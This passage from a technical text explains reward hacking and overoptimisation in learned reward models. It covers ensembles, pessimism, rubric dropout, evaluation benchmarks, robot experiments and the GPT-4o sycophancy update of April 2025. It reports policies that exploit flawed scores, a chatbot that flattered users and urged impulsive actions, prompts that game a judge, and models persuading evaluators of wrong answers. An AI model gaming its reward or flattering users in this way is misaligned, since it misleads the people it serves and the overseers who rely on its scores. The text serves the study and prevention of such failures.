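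The sacrifice is greatest on tasks people can hardly do. Suppose a reference policy succeeds once in 100 attempts and causes a disaster once in a million, and U ranks both outcomes at the top. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 succeeds almost every time and causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 attempts. If success is also a one-in-a-million event, q must be about 2 in a million for the quantiliser to succeed in half its attempts, and the other half of its attempts end in disaster. This kind of limit works only when good high-scoring options are much more common under the reference policy than bad ones.

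Heavy-tailed errors can also remove the benefit of quantilising without weakening its limit on harm. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value of options scoring above a threshold returns to the reference level as the threshold rises. A quantiliser with a very small q would then take extra risk for almost no gain.

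Arbital also objects to mild optimisation, its term for stopping at a good enough score instead of the maximum, because an option can be good enough by U and still be bad by V. In Gans's example, both the best output and the worst pass a threshold of 0.6. A system that takes the easiest qualifying output might always take the worst one, whereas sampling in proportion to the reference probabilities returns the worst one only 4 per cent of the time.

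Sampling helps there because the bad output is rare, but it does not help if the score ranks ordinary outputs wrongly. This can happen, for example, when labellers consistently prefer answers that look right to answers that are right. If U and V are negatively correlated over the reference policy's own outputs, even very light KL-penalised optimisation lowers true value, so the designer has to correct the score itself.

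## Correcting the learned objective where the data are thin

Limiting how hard a system optimises a learned score does not correct the score's errors. A designer can also change the score itself, by collecting comparisons on outputs that are scored wrongly or by lowering the score where there is little data.

### Fresh comparisons on the policy's own outputs

The simplest correction is to keep asking people to compare outputs while the policy trains. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the loop:

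1. The current policy writes two answers to a new prompt.
2. A person picks the better one, and the designer adds this comparison to the data.
3. The designer refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.
4. The policy trains against the new reward model, and the loop starts again.

In the earlier example, a score fitted to answers of 100 to 300 words kept rising with length, without limit. Once the policy starts writing 2,000-word answers, people compare those too, and the straight line no longer fits the data.

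An early experiment shows what can happen without this loop. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using a reward model fitted to comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the game score. The researchers then froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch.

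The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, although a finished reward model might be expected to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, because they found behaviour that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed. In the original runs, new labels could correct such a loophole once the agent began to use it often. Scores still dropped temporarily in some of those runs, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models.

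According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers of production systems rarely train in a single pass, and keep revising both the preference data and the reward models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of such updating at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter language model. Their offline method collected all its comparisons on the initial policy's answers. Their online method updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, and did much better with the same number of labels. When they also chose which answers to compare, they matched the offline result from 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000.

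The projected 1,000-fold reduction in labels needed, at a million labels, relies on extending the offline curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times more than the experiment used. A larger reward model both supplied the labels and scored the final policies, so the experiment does not test whether people would agree with those scores.

Fresh labels were not enough to keep training stable. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues avoided this by adding a small constant, ε, to the signal that reinforces answer A when the policy has written A and B:

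signal = P(A preferred to B) − 1/2 + ε

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that online comparisons expose ranking errors that a fixed dataset can miss, but only among the outputs that the policy produces. People will therefore not correct the score of an output that the policy has yet to find.

### Choosing which outputs to compare

People can compare only a small share of a policy's outputs, so it makes sense to have them compare those where the reward model is unsure. Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to one large reward model and had each network predict which of two answers people would prefer. From 16 answers to each prompt, they chose the pair for which the predictions had the highest variance.

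If every network gives answer A a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, the variance is zero, and a label would add little because the networks all rate the answers as equally good. If half of them give A a 10 per cent chance and half give it 90 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent, but the variance is 0.16, and a label is evidence about which half is wrong. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

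Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use disagreement to decide which prompts need an outside label at all. Each reward model in a set votes for the best of 20 answers. If p_j is the share of votes for answer j, the vote entropy is

H = −Σ p_j · ln p_j

The entropy of the models' choices is zero when they all pick the same answer and 0.69 when they split evenly between two. Prompts with high entropy go to the labeller. The models label the rest, and the policy trains on those labels. With two small language models, this method beat three alternatives that used the same number of outside labels, although those labels again came from a reward model rather than people.

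Singhal and colleagues keep the models' own labels out of reward-model training so that the models do not learn from their own mistakes, but the policy still learns from those mistakes. If every model rates the same bad answer higher, the entropy is zero, so nobody checks the prompt and training pushes the policy towards that answer.

The evidence that uncertainty is a good guide is mixed. Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing clips by disagreement was no better than choosing at random. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving that found the same for language reward models. Gleave and Irving suspected that their models were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. But the 100 networks in the DeepMind experiment also started from a single pretrained model, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

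A designer can widen the set of outputs that people compare by adding some from other sources. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that pools behaviour from the current policy with behaviour from a trusted reference policy. People may then compare a new way of exploiting the reward directly with behaviour known to be safe.

### Scoring by a low estimate

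Until people have compared an unusual output, the designer can score it cautiously. Pessimism replaces the best guess, r̂(y), with a low estimate:

U_low(y) = r̂(y) − c · s(y)

Here s(y) measures the uncertainty about output y, and c sets the degree of caution.

Suppose people have compared A with B 1,000 times but C with B only once, and C won. Maximum likelihood estimation gives C the highest score the model allows, here 2, because a higher score always makes that single win more probable. The last column subtracts 2/√m, where m is the number of comparisons with B. This is about one standard error for evenly matched outputs.

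| Output | True value | Comparisons with B | Best guess | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| B | 0 | (reference) | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |

The best guess selects C, the worst output, while the low estimate selects A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C wins its one comparison 27 per cent of the time, so choosing by best guess loses 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 on average. More comparisons of A with B would not reduce this loss.

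Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general result of this kind, assuming that true value is a weighted sum of known features. In one case with four possible outputs, choosing by maximum likelihood loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the designer collects. With high probability, the pessimistic method's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

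For a single output with features φ(y), their measure of uncertainty is

s(y) = √( [φ(y) − v]ᵀ (Σ + κI)⁻¹ [φ(y) − v] )

The matrix Σ records how much the compared outputs differed in each feature, and κ is a small number that keeps the formula defined. If the compared outputs never differed in politeness, s is large for an unusually rude answer. The vector v holds the features of a reference output, which is B in the table. A reference is useful because comparisons reveal only differences between scores.

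The guarantee depends on coverage, which here means that the comparisons provide enough information about the features of the best policy's outputs. Using the low estimate, we would still reject C after one win, even if it were really the best output. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the theorem can still guarantee results close to those of any policy that the data cover well.

The size of the penalty also matters. If the model allowed scores up to 5, C would have a low estimate of 3 and would be selected again. Zhu and colleagues' penalty grows with the range of permitted scores, which makes it safer but also more likely to reject good outputs.

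Pessimism also fails if the model has the wrong form. In the example of answer length, enough comparisons might give an estimated slope of 0.6 points per hundred words, with a standard error of 0.05. Subtracting two standard errors leaves a slope of 0.5, so the longest answer still gets the highest score. The calculation allows for uncertainty about the slope but not for the possibility that the true relationship is curved.

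Zhu and colleagues' method may not be directly usable for neural networks. They suggest a KL penalty as a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy near outputs like those in the data. They also note that active learning uses the same measure of uncertainty in the opposite way, to seek comparisons where uncertainty is greatest. A designer can combine the two by sending uncertain outputs to labellers and giving users only outputs that score well even on the low estimate.

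### Combining several reward models

Ensembles offer a practical estimate of uncertainty for neural networks. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores r₁ to r_k of several reward models:

- mean: (1/k) · Σ rᵢ
- minimum: min rᵢ
- penalised mean: mean − c · variance

The following made-up scores show how they differ, with c = 0.5.

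| Answer | True value | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Fools one model | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | −1.3 |
| Fools all five | −1.0 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The mean ranks the answer that one model overrates above the good answer. The minimum and the penalised mean rank these two answers correctly, but all three methods give the highest score to the answer that every model overrates.

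Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, neither the minimum nor the penalised mean overoptimised, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The plain mean did overoptimise when labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

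In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion, using human preference data for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. Within each group, the models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. But on the summarisation and chatbot tasks, two models pretrained from different seeds gave their highest scores to different outputs from the same set of 16 more than half the time.

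This variety helped. For the largest models in the ensembles, best-of-n summaries beat the reference policy's 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90 per cent with one that did not. (Each model can add its own constant to the scores for a prompt, which would make a minimum meaningless. The researchers therefore trained the two scores in each comparison to add up to nearly zero.)

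Some failures remained even in the more varied ensembles. Lists of a certain format appeared in about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected chatbot answers in the preference data. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, the share rose to roughly 50 per cent. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence of text they shared with the source. When the objective was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The models in the ensemble had learned similar associations, and training the policy against them produced outputs far outside the range of the data.

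### Why shared errors give no warning

Afrin and Shihab explain mathematically why an ensemble can miss such failures. In simplified form, model j's score for an output is

r_j = V + b + e_j

where b is an error that all the models share and e_j is the model's own error. Averaging reduces the e_j terms but leaves b unchanged. When one subtracts the average to measure disagreement, both V and b cancel.

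Suppose all five models give an answer a score of 2. Its true value could be 2, with no error, or −1, with a shared error of 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation from the scores alone can tell the two cases apart.

If each of J models has an error variance of σ², and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, then

variance of the average error = σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

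expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

For five models with σ² = 1, these give:

| Error correlation | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

As the models' errors become more alike, the average prediction becomes less reliable while the models appear more certain. Adding models helps little. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 models reduces error only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

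In a test with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that an ensemble of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. In another test, they used ensembles to select the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Using five models instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the mean. The comparison is rough because the model writing the answers was right only about 3 per cent of the time.

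Methods that discount uncertain rewards therefore rely on an assumption they cannot check from their own scores. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) lowers the weight of rewards where an ensemble's value estimates or the human ratings disagree, and reports up to 93.6 per cent less reward hacking. Singha explicitly assumes that the reward's average error is no larger than some increasing function of this disagreement. An error shared by the ensemble members or the raters can violate that assumption, because it can be large where disagreement is small.

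### Omitting parts of the objective at random

Another approach is to vary the objective during training, so that no single error always earns a reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Yang and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics in the ordinary way. Every 20 steps, the judge used in training and a stronger judge graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score, which served as the gold standard, peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then fell. The training judge's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72 per cent.

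They then omitted some criteria from the reward at random at each step. They scored all the answers to a given prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stayed comparable. The table gives the gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Measure | Full rubric | About 30% omitted | About 50% omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Peak | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medical | Average, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
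| Science | Peak | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science | Average, steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Omitting criteria mainly reduced the decline after the peak. In the medical test, a designer who could recognise the peak would have done about as well by stopping there. In the science test, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria omitted, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. Gains for smaller models ranged from zero to 5.3 points, and each setting had only one run.

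A possible explanation is that omitting criteria during training makes narrow advantages unreliable. Suppose one answer leads its rivals on a single criterion worth 4 points, and another leads on four criteria worth 1 point each. If each training step omits each criterion at random half the time, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is either 4 or 0, while the second is between 1 and 3 in seven steps out of eight. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a noisier training signal than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as intuition.

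Random omission is less effective when criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria all reward tidy formatting, omitting each one independently half the time removes all three in only one step out of eight. Omitting similar criteria as a group removes all three in half the steps. This version improved gold scores further in both tests and at every model size.

Random omission cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote, and it does not change the judge. Late in the medical test, the share of criteria that the training judge passed and the stronger judge rejected fell only from 40.4 to 37.2 per cent.

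*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the objective in response to the policy's behavior. Its preference model compares answers on three learned dimensions. If the differences between answers become concentrated on one dimension, the method lowers that dimension's weight and tightens the KL limit. But the preference model stays frozen, so changing the weights cannot correct a fault that affects all three dimensions.

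### When feedback comes too late or confirms the mistake

Continual updating removes the fixed objective that Marklund and colleagues' theorem assumes. Updating works best when an error appears in the outputs people compare and they recognise it before it has done much harm. Many everyday faults, such as needless lists and padded answers, meet these conditions.

Correcting the learned objective with new comparisons is much less effective against rare, serious harm. Suppose the policy exploits the score in one output out of 1,000. A batch of 64 comparisons contains 128 outputs, so the chance of seeing the exploit in that batch is about 12 per cent. In an Atari game, a late correction means some lost games. If an agent has already deleted a company's records, labelling the deletion as bad can only help to prevent a repetition. A designer can collect the comparisons in a simulation instead,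 provided it gives the agent the same opportunities. Holding back uncertain outputs also helps, except when all the reward models share the error, because the output then does not look uncertain.

Neither pessimism nor an ensemble helps much if people cannot see the fault. In the earlier example, people chose a persuasive wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, which gave it a lead of 0.4. After 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of that lead is 0.02, so a pessimistic estimate barely reduces it. The models in an ensemble trained on the same labels will probably all score the wrong answer higher too.

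Even in Atari, results were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong when people supplied the labels instead of a program that knew the score. Ibarz and colleagues found that people favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The reward models learned this preference, and the agents got stuck in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. The clips lasted under two seconds, so a person could easily miss that the agent was making no progress.

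Asghari and colleagues suggest having AI systems help with comparisons that are too hard for people. A person might check an AI-written reason for preferring one answer. This will help only if people can judge the reason more reliably than the answer itself. An assistant that makes the same mistake as the reward model may also give a convincing reason for the wrong choice.

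## Testing a learned objective before and after it is used

After fitting and correcting a reward model, a designer must still decide whether to optimise it, when to stop and whether to release the trained policy. The most direct test is to train a policy against the reward model and examine that policy. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call this the gold standard but consider it too expensive for routine use. Designers therefore start with cheaper checks.

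### Accuracy and benchmarks

The easiest check is to measure the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. This can reveal a model that has learned very little, but it cannot show that the output the model scores highest is safe, because a model with 92 per cent accuracy can still rank the worst output first.

Public benchmarks apply the same check to answers that others have collected. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts on subjects including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Malik and colleagues also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven other tests, and benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. This correlation is strong, but best-of-16 is light optimisation, with a KL divergence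 of at most 1.8.

The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against each of 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Some high-scoring reward models hardly helped because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts.

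Other researchers found weaker links between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models against 13 reward models and found correlations below 0.4, some of them negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can predict individual users' preferences, had rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results. The two benchmarks it was compared with had correlations of 0.03 to 0.14. A designer can reasonably reject a reward model for a very low benchmark score, but a high score is not enough to approve one.

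### What makes a reward model a good teacher

One reason for the weak link is that accuracy doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores. Suppose a policy usually writes answer A or answer B, and almost never the terrible answer C. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.49 and −1, which is the correct order. Another scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, which puts C above B. Training uses the answers the policy writes, so the policy learns to prefer A much faster with the less accurate model.

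Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

(variance of the scores over the policy's own outputs)^(−1/3)

If A and B are equally common, the variance is about 0.0001 under the first model and 0.16 under the second. The minimum training time is then about 12 times longer with the first model.

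The experiment used six reward models, one of which was deliberately made perfectly accurate but given a low variance. Over one pass through the training prompts, the correlation with the gain in gold score was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. These figures are rough because there were only six models, and one was built to make the point. High variance is also no evidence of safety. In a second experiment, training on the reward model with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the gold score to rise to match.

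The experiment also shows that a designer should measure a reward model's accuracy on fresh outputs from the policy that will be trained. The reward model that was most accurate on an existing dataset, at 76 per cent, was the least accurate of the five ordinary models on the policy's own outputs, at 59 per cent. Reward models with this pattern tended to cause reward hacking.

Shang and colleagues add that some errors do little harm because the starting policy hardly ever produces the outputs concerned. In their simplified model, training changes by at most ε if the total starting probability of the wrongly scored outputs is no more than

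2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

where Δ is the largest error, B is the largest size of an output's feature vector and T is the training time. With B = 1, each extra unit of training time requires those outputs to be about 22,000 times rarer. Exceeding the limit does not prove that harm will follow, but the guarantee expires quickly as training continues. It may not hold at all for a new policy that writes such outputs more often.

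Better benchmarks are possible. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation as the area between the learned and true score curves, divided by the area under the true one. In the earlier worked example, where true value was d(1 − 0.2d) and the learned score was d, this ratio is 0.5 up to the peak of true value. Measuring it for one reward model took more than 500,000 model runs, so they looked for tests that would predict it with less computation.

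One common test of a reward model on mathematics problems compares human solutions with answers from a model that has had no preference training. Scores on this test explained only 3 per cent of the variation in overoptimisation for one policy. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could tell them apart by length without checking the mathematics. Scores on a test that compared three correct answers with three incorrect ones, drawn from many models, explained 94 per cent. Kim and colleagues warn against treating even this figure as a target, because the tests that tracked overoptimisation most closely were not the best at predicting the final policy's performance.

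Some reward models are language models that write a reason before choosing an answer. *R-Align* (2026) reports that, for these models, checking both the reasons and the choices predicted the trained policies' performance far better than checking the choices alone, with a correlation of 0.947 on one dataset.

### Failures that look like success

A reward model can also have high overall accuracy because many cases are easy, yet still make one dangerous kind of mistake. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward model, Robometer, scored camera images of each attempt, while the researchers used the simulator's records to check which drawer had opened. Before training, the robot opened the right drawer in 17.2 per cent of attempts and failed by opening the wrong one in 14.1 per cent. The table gives the changes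 after training, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Actual completion of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Someone who watched only the success rate would have approved of all three. Robometer's accuracy also looked good overall, since it scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, that fell to 54 per cent, barely better than guessing. The overall figure was high because most failures were attempts that achieved little, and Robometer ranked those below successes more than 90 per cent of the time.

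The KL-penalty formula explains why both outcomes rose. Let p be an outcome's share of the starting policy's attempts. Under light optimisation its share changes by approximately

Δp ≈ p · (mean score for that outcome − mean score overall) / λ

Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong drawers and 0.32 overall. With λ = 2, the formula predicts about 2.8 points more successes and 2.0 points more wrong drawers. Wrong drawers would become more common even though they score lower than successes, because both replace low-scoring failures.

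A designer can apply this rule before training, using one batch of attempts by the starting policy. The batches in these experiments had 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a single training run. People or a simulator label each attempt, and the designer compares the mean score of each kind of failure with the mean score of the attempts that failure could replace.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube but could stack a decoy by mistake. It chose cubes by their position, so wrong stacks replaced correct ones, and the relevant comparison was between the scores of the two. In one arrangement, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55. The researchers predicted more wrong stacks, and training raised them from 20 to 69 per cent. In two other arrangements, they predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18 per cent to none. The rule gave the correct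 prediction in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training.

They also repaired the score by putting every object that the instruction did not name back in its starting position after each simulated attempt, making new images and having Robometer score those. The increase in wrong-object failures disappeared in both tasks. In 120 trials for each reward, a physical robot opened the wrong drawer 24.2 per cent of the time after ordinary Robometer training and 10.8 per cent after training on the repaired score.

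The rule helps with unforeseen maxima only if the starting policy already produces the failure and somebody recognises it as a separate kind of outcome. The formula also describes only light optimisation. Under heavy optimisation, the kind of outcome with the highest individual scores comes to dominate, whatever its average score.

### Independent judges during optimisation

During training, the designer should plot the learned score against a measure that training does not use. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) treats a rising training score as uninformative by itself, since training is designed to raise it. The researchers had two language models from other families rate the answers without seeing the rubric. At two retrieval settings, rubric training raised the average rating by 0.012 and 0.009, on a scale from 0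 to 1, compared with training on retrieval alone. The researchers argue that reward hacking could not have produced this rise, but that claim is too strong, because judges from different families can share a weakness, such as a bias toward long answers.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which an answer meets a criterion only if three leading models from different companies all agree that it does. If each model wrongly passes 10 per cent of bad answers and their errors are independent, all three wrongly pass only 0.1 per cent. The three models apply the same rubric as the training judge, so a gap between their scores and the training judge's points to the training judge's mistakes. A fault in the rubric would raise both sets of scores, so this comparison would not reveal it.

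An independent score that stays flat while the optimized score rises is also a warning. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a prompt change raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

Reading outputs can reveal this kind of trick, and the highest-scoring outputs are the most useful to read. In Gans's example, the bad output makes up 2 per cent of ordinary samples, so ten random samples have an 18 per cent chance of including it. If each of the ten is instead the highest-scoring of 20 samples, the chance is 98 per cent. Automated readers can cover more outputs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces an automated reader to detect tricks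 such as flattery and self-praise, along with a testbed in which researchers plant known biases in the judge. Success at detecting planted biases is weaker evidence that a reader will detect tricks nobody thought to plant.

The designer should also write the stopping rule before training begins. If people compare 400 answers from each saved copy of the policy with answers from the reference policy, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If ten copies are equally good, the one with the best result will look, on average, about 3.8 points better than it is, just by luck. Someone who chooses the rule after seeing the results can easily mistake that luck for a real peak in performance.

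One possible rule is to stop when the win rate has been 5 points below its best at two checks in a row, or when any listed serious failure becomes clearly more common than it was under the reference policy. The robot experiments show why the second condition is needed, since success was still rising in them. The final estimate of quality should then come from fresh prompts.

### When an audit gets worse because the policy improved

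A reward model's test result can fall even when the model has not become worse. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied verifiers that each check one of a task's two requirements. In one task, a mathematics answer had to be correct and appear in a box. The audit measured how often the format verifier, which checks for the box, scored an answer that met both requirements above a failed one.

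Let q be the share of failed answers that already have the right format. The audit result is

A = (1 − q) · A_own + q · A_cross

A_own measures how well the verifier separates successes from answers in the wrong format, the failures it is meant to detect. A_cross measures how well it separates successes from wrong answers in the right format. A perfect format verifier has an A_own of 1, but it does no better than chance on wrong answers in the right format, so its A_cross is 0.5 and its A is 1 − q/2.

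| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully successful answers | 30% | 65% |
| Answers in the right format | 42% | 98% |
| q | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Audit result, A | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Separation of format failures, A_own | 0.997 | 0.995 |

The verifier still checked format almost perfectly. Its audit result fell because the policy had nearly stopped making format mistakes, so there were almost none left to detect. In an engine-design task, another verifier's audit result fell from 0.80 to 0.51 while the policy's success rate rose from 2.6 to 9.5 per cent.

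Retraining the verifier in response can damage it. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on programs for analysing heart recordings, with a verifier that checked whether each program stayed within limits on running time and memory. They tried two types of verifier on outputs from each of two language models. In all four settings, the verifier started with a perfect score of 1.00 on the original policy's outputs. Retraining on the improved policy's outputs, labelled only by overall success, lowered this score to between 0.52 and 0.91. When the damaged verifiers helped choose the best of 16 programs, more of the chosen programs broke the limits.

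Even with correct labels for the limits themselves, the result fell to 0.77 in one of the four settings, because the improved policy produced too few failures to learn from. Adding outputs from the original policy brought the result to 1.00 in all four settings. Five of the researchers' six preregistered predictions came true. The sixth failed because retraining did not reliably improve even the audit result that had prompted it.

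The verifiers were small and checked an exact constraint, and the researchers did not retrain one the size of a language model. The audit's arithmetic applies to any verifier that checks one of several requirements. A designer who collects new comparisons should therefore keep the old failures in the data and report results separately for each kind of failure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

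The best-documented public case of these checks failing is an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, along with changes to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

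For example, suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If feedback has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply scores higher overall once w exceeds one third. Below that weight, a designer would see no change in which reply scores higher.

Offline tests before the launch generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no launch test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the positive results and decided to release the model.

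The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said that it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an optional early-testing phase and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily, because the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

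The case supports the claim that optimising for people's approval can produce behaviour the designer does not want while the designer's measures still look good. It also shows why an evaluation has to be independent of the reward. Thumbs-up data contributed to the reward, and OpenAI's user trials normally count it too, so a preference for flattery could raise both the reward and the trial results.

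The sycophancy episode is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. OpenAI published no curve of quality against optimisation pressure and no experiment that removed one change at a time, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The user-feedback signal may have been only part of the cause, alongside the other changes and their combined effect. OpenAI had also foreseen sycophancy as a risk, so this was not strictly an unforeseen maximum. The missing test and the decision to overrule the testers were failures of process, which a better reward model alone would not have fixed.

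### A retesting plan for a capability gain

The following plan combines separate findings, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Suppose an insurance company has an assistant that answers customers' questions, and it wants to replace the underlying language model with a more capable one but keep the reward model. Some of the company's old test results will no longer apply after the change.

| Past result | Use after the change |
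|---|---|
| Accuracy on the old model's answers | Detects damage to the reward model, but does not predict results with the new policy |
| KL budget or number of draws | A rough starting point at most |
| Benchmark score | A minimum standard |
| User trials of the old model | No longer count |
| Collected examples of failures | Keep all of them for tests and retraining |

The company then repeats the checks in this order.

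1. **Label the new model's answers before optimising.** Staff read 500 answers and sort them by outcome, adding new kinds of failure as they find them. Suppose 60 per cent are correct, with a mean score of 0.70. Another 8 per cent falsely promise that a claim is covered and score 0.75, and the remaining 32 per cent score 0.30. The overall mean is 0.58, so the robot-drawer rule predicts that optimisation will produce more false promises. The company must correct the score before continuing.

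2. **Test the labellers.** They judge answers whose correctness experts have already established. Language models have learned to persuade evaluators of wrong answers, so labels that were reliable for the old model may not be for the new one. If labellers prefer convincing wrong answers to right ones, the company should stop using their comparisons for such questions.

3. **Test the reward model on the new answers.** The company measures accuracy and the spread of scores, because Razin and colleagues found that different starting policies did best with different reward models. If it has to refit the model, it keeps the old failures in the data, as the verifier study recommends.

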